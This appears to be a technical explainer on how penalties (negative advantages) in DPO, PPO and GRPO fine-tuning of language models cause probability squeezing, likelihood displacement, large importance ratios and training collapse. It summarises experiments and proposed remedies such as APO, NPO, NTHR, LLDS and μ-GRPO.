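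A peakier distribution could have other causes, so the results of their attempted remedy are better evidence of squeezing. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a model of 1.8 billion parameters to imitate the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. This raises the rejected responses out of the low-probability region, where penalties have the strongest squeezing effect. The model's favourite outputs then gained probability more slowly during DPO. With ChatGPT as judge, the modified model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained one before DPO and 69% after four passes. With Claude as judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%, then fell to 54% after six passes. So squeezing does seem to reduce quality, though two AI judges of one small model aren't enough to establish by how much.

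DPO has some built-in protection because it makes smaller updates once the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are well separated. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, finds this insufficient for "easy negatives", which are rejected answers to which the model already gives a low probability.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to PPO and GRPO. Suppose a trainer reinforces token $a$ and penalises token $b$ equally at the same point in the text. The changes proportional to $p_k$ from the two updates then cancel, leaving +1 for the logit of $a$, −1 for the logit of $b$ and no change for the rest. These changes also tend to cancel at the first token of the responses in a GRPO group, because all the responses follow the same prompt and their advantages sum to zero (the cancellation is exact if each token has equal weight).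 Once the responses diverge, a penalty may have no matching reinforcement at the same point to offset it.

The effects of one update may also not last. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a fully trained model's responses and calculated whether, at earlier checkpoints, the penalties alone moved the model towards them. When training consisted only of penalties, the penalties did this consistently, which fits the idea that they implicitly steer the model towards particular alternatives. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties mostly offset the reinforcing updates and did not steer towards any stable target. Squeezing therefore reliably describes the effect of a single penalty, but it doesn't predict well how a whole run will turn out when good responses are also reinforced.

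### How hard a rare token gets hit

Some analyses use the gradient of $p_y$ where the derivation above uses the gradient of $\log p_y$. The two differ by a factor:

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_k} = p_y\,\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k}$$

The difference is large for a rare token. If the update to D in the table included the extra factor of 0.05, the probabilities would end up at about 0.61, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, almost exactly where they started, so penalising rare tokens would be nearly harmless.

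The factor of $p_y$ appears in the average over many samples. Expected reward is $\sum_y p_y r(y)$, so its gradient contains the gradient of $p_y$, which is $p_y$ times the gradient of $\log p_y$. But when tokens are sampled, D is already drawn only once in twenty times, and multiplying its update by 0.05 as well would count its rarity twice. REINFORCE therefore uses the gradient of $\log p_y$. PPO and GRPO differentiate the importance ratio, whose gradient is the ratio times the gradient of $\log p_y$. The ratio is 1 at the first step on each batch, so the penalty for a sampled D isn't scaled down by its probability there either.

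Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the $\log p_y$ form in *Experience is the Best Teacher*. They warn that when most samples are bad, penalties raise the logits of many irrelevant tokens. The logits do rise, but the probabilities of those tokens may not. Penalising a dominant token makes even irrelevant tokens somewhat more likely, while penalising a rare one usually makes them less likely.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces squeezing using the other form, which includes the extra factor. The researchers are concerned about a cycle in which reinforcing one correct solution lowers the probability of the other correct solutions, and later penalties shift probability to whatever is already most likely. Those other solutions then stop appearing in samples, so training cannot reinforce them.

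Their method, anchored policy optimisation (APO), gives each penalty a destination. When a token $y$ has a negative advantage, APO takes the eight tokens that the reference model ranks highest at that point, removes $y$ if it is among them, and calls the rest the anchor set $S$. It then replaces the importance ratio $\rho$ in the loss with

$$\tilde\rho = \lambda\,\rho - \frac{\beta}{Z_{\text{ref}}}\sum_{k\in S}\pi_\theta(k), \qquad Z_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{k\in S}\pi_{\text{ref}}(k),$$

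with $\lambda = 1.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Because the advantage is negative, training lowers $\tilde\rho$, which pushes $y$ down and pulls the anchor set up as a whole. The choice of eight comes from a test on 1,000 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math, ranked the next token of the reference solution first 84% of the time and among its top eight 97% of the time.

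On that model, APO averaged 50.7% across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.7% for GRPO and 44.5% for GRPO with a KL penalty. Without the pull, APO's average fell to 48.9%. APO's gain over GRPO was smaller on the other two models, at 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points.

APO's gain may come largely from penalising confident mistakes more heavily, rather than from reviving neglected tokens. The pull on each anchor token's logit is proportional to the token's current probability, so the most likely tokens in the set still get the largest lift. And if $y$ and the anchor set together hold nearly all the probability, raising the set's total is the same as lowering $p_y$, so the pull acts as an extra penalty of about $\beta p_y/Z_{\text{ref}}$. This adds 0.9 to the basic penalty of 1.05 for a token to which both models give a probability of 0.9, but only about 0.005 for a token at 0.05. Confident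 mistakes are the case in the table where all the alternatives gain. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.1, which penalises every mistake more heavily, reduced the average to 49.2%.

### When responses share tokens and features

So far we have assumed that training can adjust each logit independently. In a real model, the logit of token $k$ is the inner product $z_k = \langle W_k, h\rangle$, where $W_k$ is that token's vector and $h$, the hidden state, is the model's internal summary of the text so far. All tokens share the same $h$, and training changes $h$ too, so lowering one token's logit also lowers the logits of tokens with similar vectors.

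Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can make preferred responses less likely on average even as the loss improves, which they call likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiment, they trained on one prompt at a time, each with a statement to agree or disagree with and a single token as the answer. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" gained. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained.

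If each token's logit could be adjusted separately, the preferred token could not become less likely, because both tokens answer the same prompt and the update would be +1 for the preferred one and −1 for the other. But DPO also moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which changes the logit of every token $k$ in proportion to $\langle W_k,\, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token's vector $W_k$ has a single component representing agreement: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by (−1) − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. The logits then change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both.

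Displacement can be harmless. When Llama 3 was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

For longer responses, the hidden states along the way matter as well. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair by adding up the hidden states at every token of the preferred response ($H^+$) and of the rejected one ($H^-$), and computing

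$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2 .$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 response pairs with different centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) scores, the preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Superficial resemblance, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses.

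In one experiment, DPO training intended to make models refuse unsafe requests more often made them refuse less often. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the training pairs both responses were refusals, and training penalised the slightly worse one. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding a term that directly reinforced the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusals less than the filtering did.

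These pairs came from the models themselves, so sampling on-policy does not prevent displacement. Two attempts at the same mathematics problem may share most of their steps, so penalizing the wrong attempt can easily lower the probability of the right one too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to displacement in GRPO.

Shared features can also make bad behaviour more likely. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, studied models that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and found that GRPO did not stop them from pointlessly repeating actions. They argue that squeezing can't explain this. In a calculation with three actions and separate logits, penalising the worst action may make a mildly flawed one more likely for a while, but the good action always becomes more likely relative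 to the flawed one.

Their explanation is that successive prompts in such tasks differ by only one new observation. When they took a single training step on one prompt and action, the probabilities of actions after other prompts changed noticeably, and the probability of that same action changed most. Reinforcing a useful action after one prompt can therefore also make it more likely after prompts where it doesn't help.

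The average push against a flawed action weakens as the action becomes more common, once the model takes it more than half the time. If the model takes the action with probability $q$, and the action raises the risk of failure by $r$, the average push is $r\,q(1-q)$ (leaving out the division by the standard deviation). For $r = 0.1$, it falls from 0.025 at $q = 0.5$ to 0.009 at $q = 0.9$. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the share of repeated actions that the model chose in at least five out of ten trials increased during training.

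## Why can penalties drive updates that keep growing?

The objective may keep improving as a bad response becomes less likely, even after the model almost never produces it. The algorithm may also multiply a penalty by a large importance ratio, and a few unlikely tokens may cause most of the change in the network's weights. These causes can occur together, but a fix for one may not fix another.

### An objective with no limit

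As described earlier, REINFORCE without importance ratios has no natural end point when it penalises old failures. With rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline, Le Roux and colleagues show that it maximises

$$J = \sum_{y\in T^{+}} \mu(y)\log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\in T^{-}} \mu(y)\log \pi_\theta(y),$$

where $T^{+}$ and $T^{-}$ are the good and bad responses and $\mu$ is the distribution that produced them. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so the first sum has a ceiling. The second term has none. Cutting the probability of a bad response from one in ten to one in a hundred adds 2.3 to $-\log\pi_\theta(y)$. Cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million adds another 2.3, although the model would hardly ever have produced the response anyway. A single bad response is enough to make $J$ arbitrarily large.

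For one token, the gradient itself stays modest. The derivatives given earlier for the softmax imply that its length, measured on the logits, is

$$\lVert\nabla_z \log p_y\rVert = \sqrt{(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y).$$

The inequality holds because the other tokens' probabilities add up to $1-p_y$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-p_y)^2$. The gradient's length therefore never exceeds √2, or about 1.41. The gradient shrinks towards zero as reinforcement pushes $p_y$ towards 1, but when penalties push $p_y$ close to 0, its length stays between about 1 and √2, however rare the token becomes.

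The difference adds up over many updates. Suppose two tokens each start with a probability of 0.5 and the step size is 1. After 100 updates that reinforce one of them, its logit is about 5.3 above the other's and its probability is 0.995. After 100 updates that penalise it instead, its logit is about 198 below the other's, its probability is around $10^{-86}$, and the next penalty will widen the gap by 2 more. In a real network, all outputs share the same weights, so pushing one logit that far is likely to disturb many others.

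Le Roux and colleagues point out that fresh sampling slows this growth because the model seldom draws an unlikely response again. If the penalties in the example shrank with the token's probability, as they do on average under fresh sampling, the gap after 100 steps would be a little over 5 instead of 198.

On old data, multiplying each update by its importance ratio has a similar effect, because the ratio shrinks along with the response's probability. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the weight on failures must be able to fall to zero, as it does in their tapered method, because any fixed minimum above zero leaves the objective unbounded.

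They also tested REINFORCE without ratios or a KL penalty. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 write 16 solutions to each grade-school mathematics problem, then trained it on that fixed set. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the model moved away from the version that had written the solutions. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the checker needed to find the answer. The training software used gradient clipping, which shortens the overall gradient whenever its length exceeds a set limit, here 1. A single enormous gradient therefore could not have caused the collapse, and an accumulation of ordinary steps is the more likely cause.

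### Unlearning as a test case

Researchers can study this problem with few other influences in unlearning, where developers try to make a trained model forget part of its training data, such as private information. A common method, gradient ascent, lowers the log-probability of the unwanted texts. This is the same as running REINFORCE on a fixed dataset with a reward of −1 for every response.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned about all 200 and tried to make it behave as if 1%, 5% or 10% of the data had been left out of its training.

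Gradient ascent overshot the target of matching a model that had never seen the removed data. With 1% of the data to remove, the trained model came closest to the target after six update steps and then got drastically worse. Its general abilities also fell quickly, and its answers turned into gibberish. A model that has never read about an author still gives a plausible sentence about that author some small probability, but gradient ascent keeps lowering that probability without limit. Adding ordinary training on the data to be kept did not prevent the decline.

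Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), takes the loss used in DPO and removes the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each text:

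$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model assigns the text a lower probability. Once the text is a thousand times less likely than at the start, the weight is about 0.002 with $\beta = 1$ but still 0.67 with $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method reduces to gradient ascent.

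The researchers proved that in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point by a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps when the examples to forget have little in common. Under NPO, the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in steps eventually adds roughly the same distance.

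That proof doesn't cover language models, but the measurements on Llama 2 are consistent with it. On the texts to be forgotten, the KL divergence from the original model grew very rapidly under gradient ascent, but much more slowly under NPO, where it levelled off. When 10% of the data had to be forgotten, only NPO combined with training on the remaining data met the researchers' criterion for forgetting and kept most of the model's general abilities.

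Unlearning is a harsher test of penalties than most reinforcement learning, because gradient ascent alone has no good responses to reinforce and these runs trained on the same texts ten times.

### The open side of PPO's clipping

PPO and GRPO never clip the update for a penalised token that has become more likely since the model produced it. The importance ratio is then above 1, which strengthens the penalty. The table shows this for a clip range of 0.2. The gradient weight is the number that multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability.

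| Importance ratio | Objective, advantage +1 | Gradient weight, advantage +1 | Objective, advantage −1 | Gradient weight, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Leaving the weight uncapped on this side lets the penalty correct a token that has become ten times as likely when training should have made it rarer. The correction weakens as the ratio comes back down. But the trainer takes steps of finite size, and a step size that suits a weight of 1 may be far too large for a weight of 10.

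*KLip-PPO* (2026) calls the clipped objective a "one-sided trust region" (a trust region is the range within which an algorithm lets the policy move) and describes the penalty as growing without bound. The penalty on any particular token is bounded, but the bound can be very high. Since no probability exceeds 1, the ratio cannot exceed $1/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability when the model produced it. This limit is 2 for a token sampled at probability 0.5 and 1,000 for one sampled at 0.001. With an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1, the token's logit falls by $\rho(1-\rho\,\pi_{\text{old}})$, which is at most $1/(4\pi_{\text{old}})$. For the rarer token this maximum is 250, so the √2 limit no longer does much to keep the update small.

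Outside language modelling, *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) also warns that very large probability ratios destabilise PPO when the advantage is negative, and it caps the ratio.

### Where large ratios come from

The most direct source is repeated updates on the same batch, because the ratios begin to move away from 1 after the first step. A token can become more likely even though its own advantage is negative. Reinforcing a phrase in a correct solution can make the same phrase more likely in a wrong one, and penalising one token raises the probability of the most likely alternative, as in the four-token example.

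Large ratios are easiest to reach from a small starting probability. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 10, although the probability has risen by less than one percentage point. In *UP*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to how clipping treats such tokens when the advantage is positive. With an upper clip range of 0.28, a token sampled at a probability of 0.01 receives no further reinforcement once its probability passes 0.0128. Tokens with a negative advantage have no such cut-off, so if the probability of one rose from 0.01 to 0.1, its penalty would have a weight of 10.

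*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives that, after a small update, the variance of the ratios should be proportional to $(1-\pi)^2$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability when the model produced it. Measurements on 54,173 tokens gave an exponent of 1.90, close to the predicted 2. The fitted curve implies a standard deviation of about 0.07 for very unlikely tokens and 0.008 for tokens with probability 0.9. A ratio of 10 is therefore far outside the normal range, even for very unlikely tokens.

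Stale data widens the spread. Generating long responses is slow, and waiting for the last one to finish leaves hardware idle. Many developers therefore use asynchronous training, in which some machines keep generating text while others update the model. The text comes from a version of the model that is several updates old. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied lags of up to 128 updates.

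They use one ratio for the whole response, which is the product of its token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, that product is about 21,000. (The usual token-level form of PPO and GRPO avoids this multiplication.) To measure how far a few responses dominate a batch, they calculate the effective sample size from the weights $w_i$:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

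In a batch of 64 responses where 63 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 40, the effective sample size is 6.4. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on competition mathematics with data ten updates old, the effective sample size fell sharply before the reward did, even though they capped the ratios at 8. Large weights amplify both good and bad responses, so this instability is not specific to penalties.

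Ratios can differ from 1 even before the first update. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and train with another. According to Huang and colleagues, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token because of rounding errors, different hardware or low-level code, and different implementations. If the sampling program gave a token a probability of 0.002 and the training program gives it 0.02, the ratio is already 10. Developers can hide the discrepancy by recomputing the old probabilities with the training program, but the samples still come from a slightly different distribution.

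Some remedies reduce the mismatch itself. Huang and colleagues mention switching from the BF16 number format to FP16, which rounds less coarsely. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, have another source of mismatch because the two programs may choose different parts for the same token. Recording the choices made during sampling and reusing them in training reduces this mismatch.

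### How much harm large ratios do

In *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the ratios while training Qwen 3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, with four updates per batch of samples. The average ratio was 1.0002 and only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the largest was about 40. They argue that GRPO is more exposed to this problem than PPO because it gives the correct steps in a failed solution the same negative advantage as the mistake. In their view, the few tokens with extreme ratios are enough to make the model's outputs much less varied.

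Stopping penalties on tokens with ratios above 1.2 improved results. Across three sets of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved an average of 67.2% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 59.4% under ordinary GRPO.

This supports closing the open side, but it doesn't show that extreme ratios caused the problem. Liu and Chen also tried a looser limit of 3, which would have stopped a penalty with a weight of 40 just as well. With that limit, the model scored only 61.7%, and the entropy of its outputs stayed about as low as with GRPO. The tighter limit also removes penalties with weights between 1.2 and 3, and those moderate penalties may have mattered more. The evidence comes from two small models of the same family, trained with one random seed.

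Le Roux and colleagues' experiments show the effect of very large weights more clearly. They trained Llama 3 on old data without limiting the ratios for whole responses, and the gradients grew as the model moved away from the one that produced the data. With gradient clipping at 1 and about a third of the responses wrong, the model still learned as well as it did with their own method. When they raised the clipping limit to 100 and the share of wrong responses to 60%, the model's bad solutions rose from 12% before training to 31% by the end. Their own method, which never gives a response a weight above 1, did less well than before but still improved the model.

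REINFORCE without ratios had collapsed under the same gradient limit of 1. Limiting the size of each update can therefore contain the effect of a few huge weights, but a long series of ordinary steps can still lower the probability of bad responses indefinitely.

### Rare tokens and the network's weights

Unlikely tokens can dominate an update even when every ratio is 1. The trainer passes each token's logit gradient back through the network, so a longer logit gradient tends to produce a larger change in the weights. The gradient's length is at most 0.014 for a token with a probability of 0.99. For a token with a probability of 0.05, it is at least 0.95, which is at least 67 times as long. Most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict, so a small number of unlikely ones supply much of the gradient.

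*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* compared the gradients from different groups of tokens with the full gradient. The gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 was 4.09 times as long as the full gradient, while the gradient from tokens above 0.8 was half as long. One group's gradient can be longer than the full gradient because gradients in different directions partly cancel, and averaging over a small group can also inflate its length. The gradient from the unlikely tokens was also closer in direction to the full gradient.

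How much rare tokens dominate the updates depends on how often the trainer reuses its samples. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was trained on mathematics with GRPO, rare tokens had much larger gradients than common ones while training was nearly on-policy. As the data became more off-policy, the ratios of rare tokens varied more widely, clipping removed many of their updates, and common tokens became dominant. This may explain why earlier researchers reached conflicting conclusions. Those who recommended reducing the influence of rare tokens made 2 updates per batch, while those who recommended training mainly on uncertain tokens made 16.

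The paper's mathematical explanation of this reversal assumes that tokens with positive advantages have become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. It therefore leaves out the open side of PPO's clipping, which concerns penalised tokens that have become more likely. The measured gradients don't rely on that assumption.

Those measurements also don't suggest that penalties generally produce larger updates. The gradient from responses with negative advantages was 92% as long as the full gradient, while the gradient from responses with positive advantages was 122% as long. Penalties did influence the direction of the update more. The main directions of their gradient differed from those of the full gradient by 28° on average, compared with 40.5° for the gradient from responses with positive advantages.

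Removing the clipping made the gradient about 200 times as long. Under the paper's clipping rule, most of this increase must come from reinforced tokens with large ratios, because the penalties that clipping had blocked all have weights below 1. Clipping doesn't block penalised tokens with large ratios, so they were already part of the ordinary GRPO gradient, which was almost exactly as long as the on-policy one. In that measurement, at least, leaving these penalties unclipped did not make the overall update larger.

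## What do collapses look like in training runs, and what sets them off?

A training run has collapsed when its reward or the quality of its outputs falls and does not recover. The reward is a late sign of trouble because it can keep rising while the model is already becoming less sure of its correct answers. Several groups of researchers have therefore tracked the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs and rerun training with selected penalties removed. They agree that some penalties do much more damage than others, but disagree about which ones.

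### Correct answers that barely gain

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how a single GRPO update changes the probability of correct answers. They had small models write eight answers to each mathematics question, and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model to its original weights, made one update, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers.

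GRPO reinforces correct answers, so their probability should rise. Deng and colleagues found that for many questions it rose only slightly, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell for a substantial share of questions. They call this lazy likelihood displacement (LLD). It resembles the displacement that Razin and colleagues found in DPO.

They then repeated the updates with every negative advantage set to zero and nothing else changed. The correct answers gained much more, often several times as much on the questions where GRPO had done worst. This is direct evidence that the penalties had been limiting these gains. However, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, some correct answers gained more when the penalties were left in.

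Wrong answers to the affected questions tended to be nearly right. One question asked how many odd primes there are below 30. A wrong answer listed all the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token of that answer, including the correct list of primes.

Deng and colleagues derive a score for how much penalising token $k'$ of a wrong answer hurts the correct ones:

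$$s_{k'} = \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_k, h_{k'}\rangle$$

The sum runs over all tokens $k$ of the correct answers, and $h$ is again the hidden state. The factor $\alpha_{k,k'}$ is the inner product of two prediction errors. Each prediction error is a vector with 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for all others, minus the model's probabilities. Suppose the same token appears in a right and a wrong answer, and in both places the model gives probability to only one other token. Then $\alpha$ is 0.5 if the shared token has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0002 if it has a probability of 0.99. Penalties therefore do the most damage on shared tokens that the model predicts with low confidence.

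A test of the theory ranked 57 competition questions by a total score that also counts how much correct answers reinforce each other. The ten highest-ranked questions included five of the ten where correct answers had gained least. A random ranking would include fewer than two on average.

Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. In the single-update tests, removing the penalty from those tokens helped the correct answers on every question, while removing it from as many random tokens helped only modestly. In full training runs on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, NTHR raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO. These gains are small for such tests. In the run with the smallest gain, from 41.1% to 41.9%, most of the difference came from one extra correct answer on a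 set of 30 competition problems.

The same model scored 39.8% when trained without penalties, below its score with GRPO. So LLD can slow learning, but the penalties that cause it may still be useful on balance, and none of these runs collapsed.

### From slow decay to exploding gradients

LLD seems to be more dangerous in search agents, models that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train four such agents from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward of all four fell to zero within 300 steps.

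They describe three phases. At first the reward rose but the probability of correct responses hardly moved. Between about steps 60 and 120, that probability declined slowly while the reward kept rising and the gradients looked normal. After about step 120, the probability fell sharply and the gradients grew quickly. The reward began to fall before the gradients exploded.

Entropy also rose slowly and then steeply, but this is not independent evidence, because the average log-probability of a model's own responses is minus their entropy. Response length and the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so longer answers and heavier use of the search engine are unlikely causes.

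Deng and colleagues repeated the single-update test at different stages of training a 3-billion-parameter agent. Between steps 120 and 140, one update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions.

They attribute the collapse to penalties on the good beginnings of failed responses. When asked who won Australia's 2015 rugby league grand final, the agent sent nearly the same query in two responses and got useful documents about the match both times. The response that ended with "North Queensland Cowboys" was correct, but the one that ended with "North Queensland" failed, so GRPO penalised its useful search as well. By step 140, about 60% of failed responses began with a search that returned the same documents as the search in a successful response. The first search had started out more probable than the agent's next action, but by then it was less probable.

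The decline can reinforce itself because $\alpha$ rises as the model becomes less sure of a good search, so penalising that search in a failed response does more harm to successful responses. Text from the search engine adds to the problem because it is unlike the model's own writing, and the model gives lower probabilities to what it writes after reading it. Late in training, one agent responded to a question about *Green Eggs and Ham* with a long stretch of nonsense before searching. Such a response gives GRPO many improbable tokens to penalise.

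The remedy, called LLDS, adds a cost when responses that GRPO is not penalising become less likely:

$$L_{\text{LLDS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a}\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{k\in a}\Delta_k>0\Big]\sum_{k\in a}\max(0,\Delta_k),\qquad \Delta_k=\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(k)-\ln\pi_\theta(k)$$

Here $a$ runs over the actions (the stretches of text between search results) in responses with an advantage of zero or more, $k$ runs over the tokens in an action, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. The penalty applies only if the action as a whole has become less likely, and then only to the tokens in it that became less likely.

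With a weight of 0.2, LLDS kept a 3-billion-parameter agent stable for at least 500 steps. A weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. With LLDS, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 48.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for GRPO and 43.1% for PPO. The GRPO figure comes from an earlier project's best checkpoint before collapse, so part of the gain may be due to longer training.

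These experiments show that stopping the decline in probability can prevent the collapse, but they are weaker evidence that penalties caused it. Deng and colleagues did not train a search agent without penalties, and LLDS leaves the penalties in place. The LLDS term is zero at the first update on each batch, before the model has changed. The reported batch sizes give two updates per batch, so the term can act only at the second. LLDS may work partly by limiting the model's drift in general.

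Their best argument against rival explanations is that PPO is more stable on the same task. There is no obvious reason why a mismatch between the sampling and training programs, or large importance ratios, would affect PPO less. But PPO's value model can give a good search a different advantage from the bad answer that follows it, which is consistent with their explanation.

### The tokens after a nearly impossible one

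Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, deliberately trained on very old samples by making 1,024 updates per batch of responses, compared with the usual four or so. This saves time because the system switches less often between generating text and training. Their main test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model for mathematics, with no KL penalty.

With the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping blocked a growing share of the updates and accuracy levelled off early. A range of 0 to 5 let the model learn much more at first, but its accuracy collapsed partway through training. With a lower limit of 0, clipping never stops a penalty, no matter how unlikely the token has become.

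Before the collapse, the average importance ratio of penalised tokens fell sharply, whereas in stable runs it stayed close to 1. Based on this, Tian and colleagues defined a trigger as a penalised token that is less than one ten-thousandth as likely under the current model as under the old model that generated it. They then took the penalised responses that contained a trigger and removed different parts of them. The last two columns of the table come from full runs with four rounds of sampling.

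| Tokens removed | Outcome | Average share of tokens removed | Accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Collapse | – | – |
| Only the triggers | Collapse | – | – |
| Everything after the first trigger | Stable | 3.5% | 47.6% |
| Everything after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable | 3.1% | 47.9% |
| The whole response | Stable | 4.0% | 48.0% |

Removing the ordinary-looking tokens after the triggers helped, but removing the triggers themselves did not, because of how GRPO weights each token. Suppose the 50th token of a penalised response had a probability of 0.5 when the old model wrote it and now has a probability of 0.00005. The ratio of its new probability to its old one is 0.0001, so GRPO gives its penalty almost no weight. Token 51 may be as likely as before, given the 50 tokens in front of it, in which case its ratio is 1 and it receives a full penalty.

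But the current model would hardly ever write those first 50 tokens. To correct for that, the trainer would have to multiply the ratio of token 51 by the ratios of all the tokens before it:

$$R_{t-1}=\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}\rho_j=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{<t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{<t}\mid x)}$$

If the other ratios are all 1, the right weight for token 51 is 0.0001, and GRPO's weight is 10,000 times too large. The same error affects every later token in the response. The model therefore learns a great deal from situations it no longer gets into, and because all its outputs depend on the same parameters, this can damage text it still writes.

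Tian and colleagues also prove that the mismatch between the old and current models' prefixes can become arbitrarily large even when every later token has a normal ratio. The proof does not show that the mismatch causes collapse. That claim depends on the masking experiment, which used one model, and they don't report a control that removed the same number of other penalised tokens.

Their method, μ-GRPO, combines the wide clip range with a veto that drops any penalised response containing a trigger. With 1,024 updates per batch, it raised the Qwen model's average accuracy from 41.8% under ordinary GRPO to 48.0%. GRPO with four updates per batch reached 47.3%. Across five models, μ-GRPO took about two thirds as long as the four-update version of GRPO. It did at least as well on four of them and worse on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, at 48.2% against 50.3%. Each score comes from the checkpoint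 that did best on the benchmarks.

The threshold has to be very low. Raising it from one in ten thousand to one in ten reduced the Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy to 45.2%, presumably because the veto then discarded useful penalties. The veto alone also doesn't make stale data safe. When Tian and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit of 5 but kept the veto, accuracy fell to 43.6%. Under GRPO's clipping rule, that limit affects only reinforced tokens, so those tokens must have caused the drop.

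With four updates per batch, the veto never activated, so this kind of trigger cannot explain collapses in runs that use fresh samples.

### Collapse on fresh samples

Zhang and colleagues found that training on-policy, with fresh samples from the current model, is not enough to prevent collapse. It should make penalties safer, because a response that training has made unlikely is seldom sampled and penalized again. They also pointed out that PPO's clipping has no effect when the trainer takes only one step per batch.

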